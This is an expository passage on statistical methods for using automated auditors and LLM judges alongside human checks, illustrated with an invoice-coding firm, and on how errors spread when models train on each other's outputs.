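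The auditor gives a verdict on every invoice, and these verdicts contain information even though some are wrong. *Prediction-powered inference* combines them with a small number of human labels. *AutoEval Done Right* (Boyeau, Angelopoulos and colleagues, 2025) uses it to compare chatbots, image models and models that predict properties of proteins. The estimate of the error rate is

(1/*N*) Σ *ãᵢ* + (1/*n*) Σ (*aⱼ* − *ãⱼ*),

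where *ã* is 1 if the auditor flags an invoice, *a* is 1 if a reviewer finds the code wrong, and both are otherwise 0. The first sum covers the *N* invoices with only an auditor's verdict. The second covers the *n* random audits, where people can see how far the auditor's verdicts are off, and it corrects the first.

In the invoice example, the auditor flags 8% of all invoices. Suppose the 1,000 random audits contain 45 wrong codes instead of the expected 40, and 90 flagged invoices instead of 80. People's labels alone would give an error rate of 4.5%. The formula gives 8% + (4.5% − 9%) = 3.5%, which overcorrects, since the true rate is 4%.

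With this auditor, the plain formula is typically less precise than using the human labels alone, not just in this sample, because the auditor raises so many false alarms. Statisticians therefore take a weighted average of the two estimates. The best weight for the formula here is about 0.39, which gives an estimate of 4.1%. With that weight, 1,000 human labels give about the same precision as 1,400 would without the auditor.

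Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, proved how far this can go. For yes-or-no verdicts, no unbiased method can make each human label worth more than

1/(1 − ρ²)

labels, where ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the true ones. This holds however many items the judge checks. They also proved that ρ² is at most ½ if the judge agrees with the truth no more often than the model it judges gets the task right (and at least half the time). Each label is then worth at most two, so the judge can save at most half of the human labels.

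This limit applies to the invoice auditor, which agrees with reviewers on 94.4% of invoices, while the worker gets 96% of codes right. The correction in the formula means counting the auditor's errors instead of the worker's, and the auditor makes more of them. Even the best auditor of this kind could only reduce the 3,000 checks to about 1,500.

High agreement with reviewers doesn't guarantee that an auditor saves any labels. One that passed every invoice would agree with them 96% of the time and save none. A firm also can't safely use an auditor's raw verdicts to choose between two versions of its worker. When Dorner and colleagues had the language model Llama 3 70B grade ten leading models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, it got their ranking badly wrong, although it answered 79% of the questions correctly itself.

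In most of the experiments, using a judge saved fewer human labels than the theoretical limit allows, and on MMLU often far fewer. A human label combined with the judge's ratings was worth more than two labels used without a judge only when the judge assessed a clearly weaker model. Letting the judge give probabilities instead of yes-or-no answers helped a little. The judges are old by now, but replacing both the judge and the model it assesses with better ones doesn't remove the limit, because the theorem concerns the judge's accuracy *relative to* that model.

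A learning stack might exceed the limit, because an auditor trained on many corrections can become more accurate than the worker. Dorner and colleagues expect larger savings where checking is much easier than doing the task, or where there is plenty of data to train a specialised auditor. If the auditor makes only a fraction ε of the worker's errors, the limit rises from 2 to 2/ε. With a tenth as many errors, the limit is 20, so 150 human labels might estimate the error rate as precisely as 3,000 would without the auditor. But if only 0.1% of codes are wrong, a sample of 150 will usually contain no wrong codes, and the firm will have little evidence of how well its auditor detects the errors that remain.

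### Correcting for the auditor's mistakes

Another method uses the auditor's miss rate and false-alarm rate directly. Rearranging the earlier formula for the escalated share *s* gives the worker's error rate:

*e* = (*s* − *f*) / (1 − *m* − *f*)

If the auditor flags 8% of invoices, with a 5% false-alarm rate and a 20% miss rate, the estimated error rate is (8% − 5%) / (100% − 5% − 20%), or 4%. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) recommends a version of this formula, with a confidence interval that allows for uncertainty in all three rates.

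Unlike prediction-powered inference, the formula can use older human labels even if the worker's error rate has changed. Suppose the error rate rises from 4% to 8% while the auditor stays the same. The auditor now flags 11% of invoices, and the formula correctly gives 8%. Prediction-powered inference with last month's audits would add the difference between last month's error rate and flag rate, giving 11% + (4% − 8%) = 7%. Fresh random audits would avoid that mistake.

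The formula fails if the auditor's own rates change, which can easily happen when the worker retrains. Suppose the worker stops making the easy errors. Its error rate falls to 2%, but the auditor now misses half of the remaining errors. The auditor then flags 5.9% of invoices, and the formula with the old rates estimates an error rate of 1.2%.

The error rate is also harder to estimate when errors are rare. If 0.1% of codes are wrong and the false-alarm rate is 5%, nearly all flags are false alarms, and overestimating the false-alarm rate by a tenth of a percentage point would make the estimated error rate negative. Lee and colleagues worked out when the method beats having people label a random sample. By their condition, an auditor that is equally reliable on right and wrong codes must judge about 96.6% of each correctly if the worker's error rate is 4%, and 99.9% if it is 0.1%. The invoice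 auditor falls well short, and using it this way would take about 2.4 times as many human labels as simply counting errors to reach the same precision.

None of the seven judges that Lee and colleagues tested on Chatbot Arena conversations met the condition, though stronger ones such as Claude Opus 4.6 came closer. GPT-4.1-mini met it on an easier set of comparisons. The method can therefore already reduce the number of human labels needed where a judge is accurate enough, but the accuracy required rises as the worker improves.

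Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, test whether an error rate is below a given limit. They translate the limit into a maximum flag rate, then lower that maximum to allow for uncertainty about the auditor. Suppose the invoice firm wants to show that its worker's error rate is below 5%, which corresponds to a flag rate of 8.75%. If the firm knew the auditor's rates exactly, it could accept a flag rate of up to about 8.6%, and the worker would pass with the observed 8%. With rates estimated from 1,000 random audits, the maximum falls to about 7.5%, and the worker fails despite a true error rate of 4%. Feng and colleagues found that having to estimate these rates made all the practical methods they compared substantially less likely to pass workers who meet the limit.

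Later refinements have reduced this uncertainty somewhat. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) estimates the failure rate and the judge's error rates together, while keeping the judge's rates within a range that is plausible given the human labels. This adds a little bias but reduces random variation. The method reduced the average squared error by up to about 9%, or about 30% when items were grouped by the judge's confidence. The gains were largest where there were few human labels.

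A correction can also make things worse if it rests on a wrong guess about the judge's bias. Language models often prefer long answers, which is a reason to correct for length, but in a set of ranked chatbot answers called Nectar, longer answers did tend to rank higher. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) corrected for length there, and the share of the top two answers that the method found fell from 58% to 52%. An invoice firm that discounted flags on long invoices could make the same mistake if long invoices really are harder to code.

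### Old checks and present errors

All these methods need human labels that are relevant to the current system. Reviewers can check an expense code the same day, but a bank may learn only weeks later that a payment was fraudulent. *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?* (Deng, 2026) examines how much automation such delayed evidence can justify. In this setting, a model gives each payment a fraud score. The bank automatically approves payments with low scores, may block those with high scores, and leaves the rest to analysts. It also audits a random share of the automatic decisions.

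Deng first proves that past audits cannot guarantee anything about present errors without an assumption about how things change. The proof compares two worlds with identical records up to today. In one, every payment the bank approves today is honest, and in the other, every one is fraudulent. Any rule that uses only the records makes the same decision in both worlds, so it cannot keep the error rate below a limit in both. More past audits don't help, because their results would also be the same in both worlds.

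The bank therefore has to assume in advance a maximum daily rise in risk. Deng's method multiplies this rise by the average age of the audits in days, then adds the result to an upper bound on the error rate in the audited sample. The bank calculates this total for a range of cut-off scores and uses the most permissive score whose total is within its limit.

On one day in the study's data on online payments, for example, 6,643 audits had found 85 frauds. This gave an upper bound of 1.906% on the fraud rate, below the 2% limit. Assuming the rate had not changed since the audits, the bank could automatically approve 2,777 of the day's 3,267 payments. But the audits were 15 days old on average, so allowing for a daily rise of 0.01 percentage points would have increased the bound to 2.06%. The bank would then have needed a stricter cut-off, sending more payments to analysts. Over the whole test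 period, the same allowance reduced the share of online payments decided automatically from 84.4% to 71.1%.

Allowing for change also raises the number of checks needed under the rule of three. If the limit is 0.1% and half of it has to cover possible change, the bank needs about 6,000 clean checks instead of 3,000. If possible change takes up the whole limit, no number of old checks is enough.

Deng tested the method on three public datasets, each with a different audit rate and an assumption of no change:

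| | Online payments (IEEE-CIS) | Card payments (ULB) | Bitcoin transactions (Elliptic++) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random audit rate | 10% | 20% | 30% |
| Limit on fraud among approved items | 2% | 0.1% | 2% |
| Decided automatically | 84.4% | 67.4% | 81.3% |
| Left to analysts | 15.6% | 32.6% | 18.7% |
| Extra work from random audits | 8.5% | 13.4% | 24.4% |
| Total human workload | 24.1% | 46.0% | 43.1% |
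| Actual fraud among approved items | 1.38% | 0.013% | 1.93% |

The share of automatic decisions overstates the savings, because people still audit some of those decisions. For the Bitcoin transactions, random audits took more human work than the cases left to analysts. Average error rates stayed within the limits, though only barely for Bitcoin. For the card payments, the share of automatic decisions depended heavily on which cases were drawn for audit, ranging from about a third to over 95% across ten random draws. Fixed thresholds set from earlier audits would have required less human work there (29.1%) and also kept the average error rate within the limit.

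Auditing less doesn't always save work. Deng compared four audit rates for the online payments, with results arriving after three days:

| Random audit rate | Total human workload |
|---|---|
| 5% | 27.0% |
| 10% | 23.2% |
| 20% | 29.5% |
| 30% | 37.6% |

At a 5% audit rate, the bank had too little evidence to automate as much as it did at 10%, so analysts had to review more payments. Above 10%, the audits took more work than they saved. But when results arrived without delay, a 20% rate gave the lowest workload for both the card payments and the Bitcoin transactions. An invoice firm therefore can't just adopt 10%, and it may need to change its rate over time.

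These results depend heavily on the assumption of no change. If the bank allowed the risk to rise by 2.5% of the limit per period (a day for online payments, an hour for card payments), automation fell to 5.4% in both payment datasets and to 59.5% for the Bitcoin transactions. With an allowance of 10%, it fell to zero in all three. On a fourth dataset, of synthetic account applications, automation stayed above 99% even with the 10% allowance, contrary to what Deng's test plan required. The right allowance therefore depends on the application, and the historical data were too sparse to estimate it.

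Setting the allowance for an upward trend too low can lead the method to approve unsafe automation. In a simulation where the true error rate was slightly above the limit, ignoring a real upward trend led to wrong approval in up to 99.96% of cases, compared with about 4% when the allowance was right. When the allowance was too high, the method almost never approved automation, even where it was safe.

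Deng simulated the random audits and the delays, and no analysts took part, so the study doesn't show what a bank would save in practice. Its average workloads also don't reflect the peaks. For the card payments, analysts would have had to check everything in at least 5% of the periods.

A larger company would probably need human review for a smaller percentage of its payments. The online payments numbered only a few thousand a day, so a 10% audit rate was needed to collect 6,643 audits quickly enough. With 100 times as many payments, a 0.1% rate would produce the same number of audits. All else equal, total human workload would fall from 24.1% to about 15.7%. Nearly all of the remaining work would be payments that the model could not sort well enough to decide automatically.

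## When do models trained on each other's outputs correct errors, and when do they spread them?

In the first invoice example, people check 8,920 of 100,000 invoices, which leaves 91,080 codes unchecked. The firm could use these as extra training data. They cost nothing and more than 99% of them are right, but 792 are wrong. A new worker trained on them may repeat those errors, or it may be more accurate than the old worker that produced the codes. The outcome depends largely on whether the errors follow a pattern.

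Suppose the old worker coded 1,000 bills from plumbers and got 50 wrong at random. A new model trained on this work can't predict which bills are the exceptions, so the best rule it can learn is to code every plumber's bill as "Repairs", which gets all 1,000 right. The old worker also wrongly coded 50 grocery receipts from directors as "Purchases". Those errors follow a simple rule, which the new model learns as easily as a correct one, so it repeats all 50.

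Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, tested this difference at OpenAI on a set of science questions. They built a teacher model whose answers the student model could reproduce exactly. The student copied many of the teacher's errors and was hardly more accurate than the teacher. They then randomly flipped some of the correct answers until these labels were as inaccurate as the teacher's. A student trained on them was much more accurate than the labels. When they added random errors to the answers of a teacher that was easy to imitate, the student filtered out the added errors but only recovered to about the teacher's original accuracy.

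Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, worked out exactly how much of a teacher's error passes to a student that is a linear model. The student inherits the errors it can represent and filters out the rest. In one example, the teachers have an average squared error of 5 in two cases, but the student's error is 3 in one and 6 in the other. Unlabelled data can't always show whether a student will be more or less accurate than its teacher. Li and Cai constructed two cases with the same teacher and identical unlabelled data, where the student is more accurate than the teacher in one and less accurate in the other. Any method of telling these cases apart without correct labels will be wrong at least half the time in one of them. An invoice firm therefore needs some human-checked codes just to decide which models to learn from. In Li and Cai's setting, the number of codes it needs depends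 on how many teachers there are, and a more complex student doesn't require more.

### Self-training

The simplest way to use unchecked codes is *self-training*. A model learns from some human labels, labels new items itself, and then trains on its own labels, often only the ones it is most confident about.

Wei, Shen and colleagues (2020), in *Theoretical Analysis of Self-Training with Deep Networks on Unlabeled Data*, proved when this reduces errors. Their student has to fit the teacher's labels and also give the same answer when an item changes slightly. For an invoice, a slight change might be a new date or a different order of lines. Two invoices are neighbours if slight changes could make them look the same. The proof needs three conditions:

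- The teacher gets less than a third of each class wrong.
- Any small group of invoices from one class has a neighbourhood more than three times its own size. This is called *expansion*, and *c* is the factor by which the group grows.
- Slight changes hardly ever move an invoice into a different class. The share of invoices for which they could is μ.

Suppose the teacher has put a batch of plumbers' bills in the wrong account. If the student copies that error, it must also put the neighbouring bills in the wrong account, because it has to treat similar bills alike. Most of those neighbours have correct labels, so the student would contradict more labels by copying the error than by correcting it. Wei and colleagues showed that the best student's error rate is at most

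2/(*c* − 1) × the teacher's error rate + 2*c*/(*c* − 1) × μ.

If the teacher gets 4% wrong, *c* = 6 and μ = 0.1%, the limit is about 1.8%. At *c* = 3, the formula doesn't guarantee any improvement.

The first condition is much stricter than it looks because it applies to each class separately. If 300 of the week's receipts belong in directors' loan accounts and the worker codes 250 of them as "Purchases", the errors affect only 0.25% of all invoices but 83% of that class. The theorem also assumes that every input has a single right answer. That assumption fails if two supermarket receipts are identical but one is for the business and the other is for the director's home. Self-training would push both into the more common account.

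### Two models with different information

*Co-training* uses two models that each see a different part of every item. Each model labels the items it is most confident about, and both then train on the enlarged set of labels. *Combining Labeled and Unlabeled Data with Co-Training* (Blum and Mitchell, 1998) used this method to find the home pages of university courses. One model used the words on each page, and the other used the words in links to that page. Training started with 12 pages labeled by humans. In each of 30 rounds, each model added labels for the page it rated most likely to be a course home page and the three it rated least likely.

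| Error rate | 12 human labels only | After co-training |
|---|---|---|
| Page text | 12.9% | 6.2% |
| Link text | 12.4% | 11.6% |
| Both combined | 11.1% | 5.0% |

The combined error rate fell by more than half without any additional human labels. The model that used links barely improved, however. The test was also small, with 1,051 pages and five random splits of the data.

Blum and Mitchell also proved that co-training can reach any desired accuracy from a first model that is only slightly better than chance. The proof assumes that either part of an item is enough to determine the right label, and that the two parts are statistically independent among items with the same label. The first model's errors then act as random noise in the second model's training labels, and the second model can average them out if its task is learnable from noisy labels.

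A firm might give one model the supplier's name and the other the descriptions of the purchases. Neither input would show who a director's groceries were for, so the first assumption fails for those receipts. The second assumption fails more widely. Even among invoices that all belong in "Repairs", plumbers write about boilers and garages write about brakes, so the supplier's name still helps a lot in predicting the descriptions. Blum and Mitchell conceded that their result was strong enough to cast doubt on the assumption's plausibility.

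If the assumption does hold, the firm can estimate errors by counting disagreements. Dasgupta, Littman and McAllester, in *PAC Generalization Bounds for Co-training* (2001), proved this for models that may also decline to answer. With plenty of unlabelled data, a model's error rate on the items it answers is at most about

*d* / (1 − 2*d*),

where *d* is the share on which it disagrees with the other model. If they disagree on 2%, the limit is about 2.1%. (A few human labels are still necessary, because two models that had swapped the names of two accounts would agree perfectly.)

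Dasgupta and colleagues called the independence assumption "at best only approximately true in practice". This matters a lot for a learning stack because the worker and the auditor usually read the same invoice. If both always accept "Purchases" for supermarket receipts, they never disagree about those receipts, and *d* doesn't show how many of those decisions are wrong. *Theoretical Foundation of Co-Training and Disagreement-Based Algorithms* (2017) also describes work in which researchers trained the two models on the same data with different learning algorithms. This can stop the models from sharing some errors, but not those caused by missing information.

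### Weak teachers and strong students

Self-training and co-training start from models of similar strength. Burns and colleagues mainly asked whether a weak model could train a much stronger one, as a stand-in for people supervising AI systems more capable than themselves. They called this *weak-to-strong generalisation* and measured it by how much the student closes the gap between the teacher's performance and its own performance when trained on correct labels. If those scores are 60% and 90%, a student that gets 75% right after training on the teacher's labels has recovered half of the gap.

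When a model at about the level of GPT-2 (2019) trained GPT-4 (2023) on language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the gap between its teacher's performance and its own when trained on correct labels. Rewarding GPT-4 during training for confident answers, even where they contradicted the teacher, raised this to nearly 80%. Larger students copied fewer of the teacher's mistakes than smaller ones did. The results were much worse for predicting which chatbot answers people prefer, the task that most resembles an auditor's. Two improvements together raised the share recovered on that task to about 30–40%, but one of them used correct labels to decide when to stop training.

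In an experiment with images, Burns and colleagues used the same teacher for two students:

| | Teacher | Student with teacher's labels | Student with correct labels | Gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker student | 56.6% | 60.7% | 63.7% | 58% |
| Stronger student | 56.6% | 64.2% | 74.9% | 42% |

The stronger student ended up more accurate but recovered less of what it could have learned. *Co-Supervised Learning* (2024) confirmed the pattern with a fixed student and teachers of varying quality. The student recovered a smaller share of the gap when the teacher was further behind it.

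Theorists have since explained parts of this in simple models. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) lists several advantages that earlier work had given the student, such as more capacity, or training that stops before it has absorbed the teacher's errors. It then describes a case where the student has none of these advantages and sees too few of the teacher's labels to reproduce the teacher exactly. *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* (Oliveira and Paquette, 2026) finds large gains in a simple two-layer network, where the student's error scales as the square of the teacher's, so if the teacher's error falls to a tenth, the student's falls to a hundredth.

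In the same theory, a student in linear regression can filter out a teacher's random variation, but features the teacher lacks entirely limit what the student can learn (*What Makes a Strong Model?*, 2026). *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) concludes that training for too long also does harm, because the student begins to fit the teacher's errors.

In Anthropic's recent *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues spent seven days tuning four known methods on a test of chat preferences and recovered at most 23% of the gap. Nine AI agents then found a method that recovered 97%, in five days and at a cost of about $18,000. That method also worked on mathematics and code, while another of the agents' methods worked on mathematics but failed on code. A third method, which had recovered 78% in the original test, gained only half a point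 on a production model, within the noise. Wen and colleagues suspect that they didn't draw out the production model's knowledge well enough. A weak teacher can be enough in some settings, but a firm can't assume that a method will work on its own data.

Burns and colleagues also warned that their results might be too optimistic, because future models may be very good at predicting human mistakes. In a learning stack, the auditor is already trained to predict reviewers' verdicts, including the mistaken ones.

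### When generated data replace real data

*Model collapse* is the gradual decline of a model that trains repeatedly on its own output. Shumailov and colleagues popularized the term in 2024 with a study of generative models trained on the output of earlier versions. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) attributes the decline mainly to a steady loss of information about the real data.

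Models trained on each other's outputs lose rare cases most easily. Suppose one invoice in 10,000 is for asbestos removal, and each new model trains only on 10,000 invoices that the previous model generated. Even if the first model reproduces the true frequencies perfectly, there is a 37% chance that its 10,000 invoices include none for asbestos removal. In that case, neither the next model nor any later one can learn about them.

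Gerstgrasser and colleagues replied in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) that collapse depends on throwing the old data away. When they kept the real data and added each generation's output to it, the models didn't collapse. This is a good reason for an invoice firm to keep every human correction. But *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) notes that generated data come to outweigh the real data in such a mixture, and that the final model is still worse than one trained on real data alone. Keeping only a small share of the real data may not be enough either. Shumailov and colleagues ran one language-model experiment with none of the original data and another with 10% of it. A later analysis of their published figures, *Benchmarking Recursive-Collapse Warning Claims Under Matched False-Positive Control* (2026), found a sharp drop in a rough measure of diversity in both.

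A learning stack has an advantage because real invoices keep arriving and the models generate only the codes. An invoice for asbestos removal will still arrive, but its correct code can disappear if the worker stops using that account and the auditor has never seen a reviewer choose it. Gerstgrasser and colleagues left for later work two variations that more closely resemble a learning stack, one that adds new real data in every round and one in which people filter the generated data.

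### How good does the filter have to be?

In a learning stack, the auditor can filter the worker's codes before they become training data. *Beyond Model Collapse* (2024) tested such a filter on arithmetic problems. Without a filter, a model trained on 10 million generated solutions did worse than the model that generated them, despite having 50 times as much training data. With a perfect filter, accuracy nearly doubled. On a scale where 0.5 means choosing solutions at random and 1 means a perfect filter, the new model overtook the old one when the filter scored around 0.6. A mediocre filter may therefore be enough for one round of improvement.

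Over many rounds, however, the verifier's own errors come to dominate. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) analyses a model that generates data, has a verifier accept or reject each item, and retrains on the accepted items. The verifier accepts items close enough to its own estimate of the truth, so the accepted items lean towards that estimate. In the paper's linear setting, each round moves the generating model closer to the verifier's estimate by a fixed factor, apart from random noise that shrinks as the amount of data grows.

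Suppose that 10% of supermarket receipts are private shopping, the worker starts with an estimate of 20%, and the auditor accepts codes as though the share were 6%. If each round halves the distance between the worker and the auditor, the estimates develop like this:

| Round | Worker's estimate | Distance from the truth |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 20% | 10 points |
| 1 | 13% | 3 points |
| 2 | 9.5% | 0.5 points |
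| 3 | 7.75% | 2.25 points |
| 4 | 6.9% | 3.1 points |
| Many | 6% | 4 points |

The worker improves over the first two rounds. Further rounds undo part of the gain, though the worker still ends up better than it started. If the auditor's estimate of the share were correct, every round would help. The loop would do lasting damage if that estimate were further from the truth than the worker's. A stricter auditor gets the worker to the same end point faster.

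Yi and colleagues then tried this on images of handwritten digits. They trained a generator on only 500 real images and let a verifier keep the most realistic 10% of its output in each of 40 rounds. The generator reached 21.2 on a standard measure of image quality, where lower is better, compared with 17.6 for a generator trained on all 60,000 real images. Without filtering, quality collapsed. But the best verifier had itself trained on 60,000 real images, so the improvement came indirectly from real data. With verifiers trained on less real data, the generator stopped improving early or got worse. On news summaries, a small language model also improved for several rounds and then levelled off. Its verifier compared each summary with one written by a person.

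Filtering can also remove the rare cases that the firm most needs to keep. Keeping old data in the training set prevented collapse for Gerstgrasser and colleagues, but *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* (2026) finds that even with the old data, variety collapses when a filter keeps only the new items closest to a target. If the invoice firm trains only on codes that the auditor is very sure about, it will add thousands of electricity bills and hardly any unusual contracts.

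A model can also learn errors from solutions with correct final answers. *Reliable Self-Improvement Training by Verifying Reasoning, Not Just Answers* (2026) describes mathematical solutions in which two mistakes cancel out. A filter that checks only the final answer keeps these solutions, and the model learns the bad arithmetic. Similarly, a worker might code a garage's bill as "Motor repairs" because of the garage's name. That code is correct when the bill is for repairs, but wrong when the garage sells the firm a van.

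The filter may stop working without anyone noticing. *Recoverability and Verifier Strength* (2026) describes a platform where a language model scores how varied each training dataset is and blocks those that score too low. In 9 of 37 configurations, the scores were the same no matter how unbalanced the data were. All nine used the smallest of three models, which was the one in actual use, and the software gave no error message.

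### Letting the truth back in

The results of Yi and colleagues assume a verifier that never changes. In a learning stack, people's corrections also retrain the auditor, so the point the worker moves towards can get closer to the truth.

*Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026) compares the two situations on a programming task. In each round, a model generated 512 programs and a trained verifier picked the 32 it rated highest. In one version, the researchers ran those 32 programs and retrained the verifier on the results. The true score of the selected programs rose from 0.154 to 0.306. In the other, the verifier stayed fixed, and the score fell from 0.154 to 0.125.

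This experiment checked the programs that the verifier scored highest, whereas escalation sends people the invoices that the auditor marks as uncertain. The result suggests that a firm should have people check some of the codes that the auditor rates as safest, in addition to the random audits.

A rate of human checking that works for one kind of error can be far too low for another. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) studies models that learn from a verifier with systematic errors. Some of the models stopped improving early, and using a perfect verifier in one of every ten training steps mostly solved that problem. Other models collapsed. For them, using the perfect verifier in one step in ten only delayed the collapse slightly, but using it in one step in two prevented it.

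### When fixing one model breaks another

Retraining can also create errors that no model made before. Suppose a hospital group uses account 410 for repairs and 420 for purchases, while all the firm's other clients do the reverse. The worker applies the usual numbers, so the firm adds a small model that learns from corrections to swap the two codes for this client, which fixes the results. Later, the worker retrains on the same corrections and learns the hospital's numbering itself. The small model still swaps the codes, so it now makes the worker's correct codes wrong.

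Sculley and colleagues called such chains *correction cascades* in *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (2015). Developers stack one correcting model on another until improving any single part makes the whole system worse. The paper recommended teaching the original model the difference directly, for instance by giving it the client's name as an input, or building a separate model despite the extra work. It also warned that other software may use a model's output without the model's developers knowing, so changing the model can cause errors there too.

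An auditor that only accepts or rejects codes can't turn a right code into a wrong one, though its miss rate may still change when the worker retrains. Auditors that make repairs, like the agents in the Lean project, carry the full risk of a cascade unless something checks those repairs.

### What happens if the firm cuts its human checks?

A simple model combines these effects. Let *s* be the share of invoices with a systematic error in one round of training. In the next round, it is

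*s*′ = *a*(1 − *h*)*s* + *n*.

People remove a share *h* of the systematic errors before the models retrain. Each remaining error leads to *a* errors in the next round. Training filters errors out if *a* is below 1 and amplifies them if *a* is above 1. The last term, *n*, covers new errors, such as those from a correction cascade or a new supplier.

Suppose that *a* = 1.1, *h* = 20% and *n* = 0.2%. Each round then multiplies the old errors by 1.1 × 0.8 = 0.88 and adds 0.2%. The error rate settles where the two balance, at 0.2% / (1 − 0.88), or about 1.7%. It has stayed there for months when a manager decides that such a reliable system needs less checking, and *h* falls to 5%. Each round now multiplies the old errors by 1.045:

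| Weeks after the cut | Systematic errors if *h* stays at 20% | Systematic errors if *h* falls to 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.7% | 1.7% |
| 1 | 1.7% | 1.9% |
| 5 | 1.7% | 3.2% |
| 10 | 1.7% | 5.0% |
| 26 | 1.7% | 14.7% |

The checks that the manager cut had helped keep the error rate low. The mistake would also be hard to notice early. In the first week, 1,000 random audits would find about 19 systematic errors instead of 17, a difference well within normal variation. If the firm noticed after ten weeks and restored the old level of checking, the error rate would still be about 2.6% ten weeks after that.

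With *a* = 1.1, the error rate levels off only if people remove more than 1 − 1/1.1, or about 9%, of the systematic errors in each round. With *a* = 0.8, the same cut in human checks would raise the error rate from 0.56% to 0.83%, and even with no human checks it would settle at 1%. The danger of cutting checks therefore depends mostly on *a*.

Random errors have a low *a*, since students tend to filter them out. The experiments by Burns and colleagues suggest that *a* is close to 1 for errors that a student can easily imitate. Values above 1 require feedback that makes an error grow. Quintin Pope, an AI safety researcher, describes a hypothetical case of such feedback in an online post. A model with a slight bias against a group of people cleans its own training data by removing texts it judges implausible. It removes slightly too many favourable texts about the group, so the next model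 is more biased and removes more. An auditor with a slight preference for "Purchases" could filter an invoice firm's training data in the same way. None of these studies measured *a* in a working stack.

*h* also differs between kinds of error. It is about 80% for all wrong codes in the first invoice example, but only 1% for the directors' groceries if the auditor always passes them. With *h* = 1%, any *a* above about 1.01 lets the error grow. But if one correction teaches the models to recognise similar cases, finding a single private receipt may remove many others.

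In the model, errors grow forever, which can't happen in practice. Yi and colleagues' result suggests that they would level off when the worker's errors match the auditor's, provided the auditor stays fixed. If the auditor also retrains on codes that nobody has checked, its errors can grow along with the worker's.

The experiments with fixed verifiers and occasional true checks fit this warning, but none involved a firm that reduced its human review after a long run of good results. Before cutting review, a firm could test this by retraining one copy of its models on all of the week's corrections and another on only a quarter of them. After several rounds of this, people would check both copies' results on the same random sample of invoices.

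## Does a second automated auditor catch what the first one misses?

If one auditor keeps missing the same errors, the firm can add another. The benefit depends on how often the two miss the same ones. Suppose each auditor misses 10% of wrong codes. If their misses are independent, only 10% × 10% = 1% of wrong codes get past both. In general, the share that both miss is

*p*² + ρ*p*(1 − *p*),

where *p* is the miss rate of each auditor and ρ is the correlation between their misses (0 if they are independent, 1 if they are identical). With ρ = 0.5, 5.5% of wrong codes get past both. The second auditor then catches 45% of the first one's misses, instead of 90%.

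A second auditor also raises its own false alarms. The table below uses the rates from the first invoice example (20% of wrong codes missed, 5% of right codes flagged) and leaves out random audits. It assumes that an invoice goes to a reviewer if either auditor flags it. In the last column, the correlation applies to both misses and false alarms.

| | One auditor | Two, independent | Two, correlation 0.5 |
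|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong codes missed | 800 | 160 | 480 |
| Right codes flagged | 4,800 | 9,360 | 7,080 |
| Invoices people check | 8,000 | 13,200 | 10,600 |

With either pair, reviewers do about eight extra checks for each extra error they find. At £1 a check and £10 an error, the second auditor is just worth using. It stops being worth it if the auditors tend to miss the same errors but raise different false alarms. With a correlation of 0.5 for misses and none for false alarms, finding each extra error takes about 15 extra checks. The firm could instead escalate only the invoices that both auditors flag, which reduces false alarms, but two independent auditors would then miss 36% of wrong codes.

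Adding more auditors may catch few additional errors. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) assigns each wrong answer its own probability of getting past a checker. Answers with a probability near 100% get past any number of similar checkers. Suppose 400 of the 4,000 wrong codes look right to every auditor, and each auditor independently misses one in nine of the rest. One auditor misses 800, two together miss 444 and three miss 405, and adding more can never bring the total below 400. If each auditor instead missed 20% of all the wrong codes independently, three together would miss only 32.

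### How often models make the same mistakes

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared models' answers on two public leaderboards of multiple-choice questions, one with 349 models and the other with 71. When both models in a pair got a question on the first leaderboard wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% if they had picked wrong answers at random. On the second, the figures were 60% and 33%. An auditor that does the task afresh and compares its answer with the worker's will approve the worker's mistake whenever it makes the same one.

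More accurate models shared more of their mistakes, even when they came from different companies. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend among 130 models. Their measure of similarity is

(observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement),

where the expected agreement is that of two independent models with the same accuracies. The measure also takes account of how probable each model rates each answer.

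In a second experiment, nine models judged free-text answers from 39 models without an answer key. Each judge gave higher scores to models that resembled it, even after Goel and colleagues controlled for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B accepted 71% of the answers from the smaller Qwen2.5-7B and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although Llama did better on the multiple-choice version of the questions (51% against 41%). The experiment doesn't prove that similarity caused the higher scores. To test that, researchers would need to make a model less similar to the judge without making it less capable.

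Two auditors can miss fewer of the same errors even as their misses become more correlated, because better models also make fewer mistakes. If each auditor misses 20% of errors and the correlation between their misses is 0.3, 8.8% of errors get past both. If their miss rates fall to 5% while the correlation doubles to 0.6, only 3.1% do.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested a panel of nine models from seven families, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The models judged how pairs of sentences relate, for instance whether one contradicts the other, and the majority view of 100 people counted as the right answer. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39. A standard formula converts this into a number of independent votes:

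9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39) ≈ 2.2.

With the same correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth only about 2.6 votes. By the same measure, human panels were worth 4.0 to 5.8 votes on the three datasets Kohli used. On the main dataset, the models' majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model. On the other two datasets, the best single model beat the majority vote.

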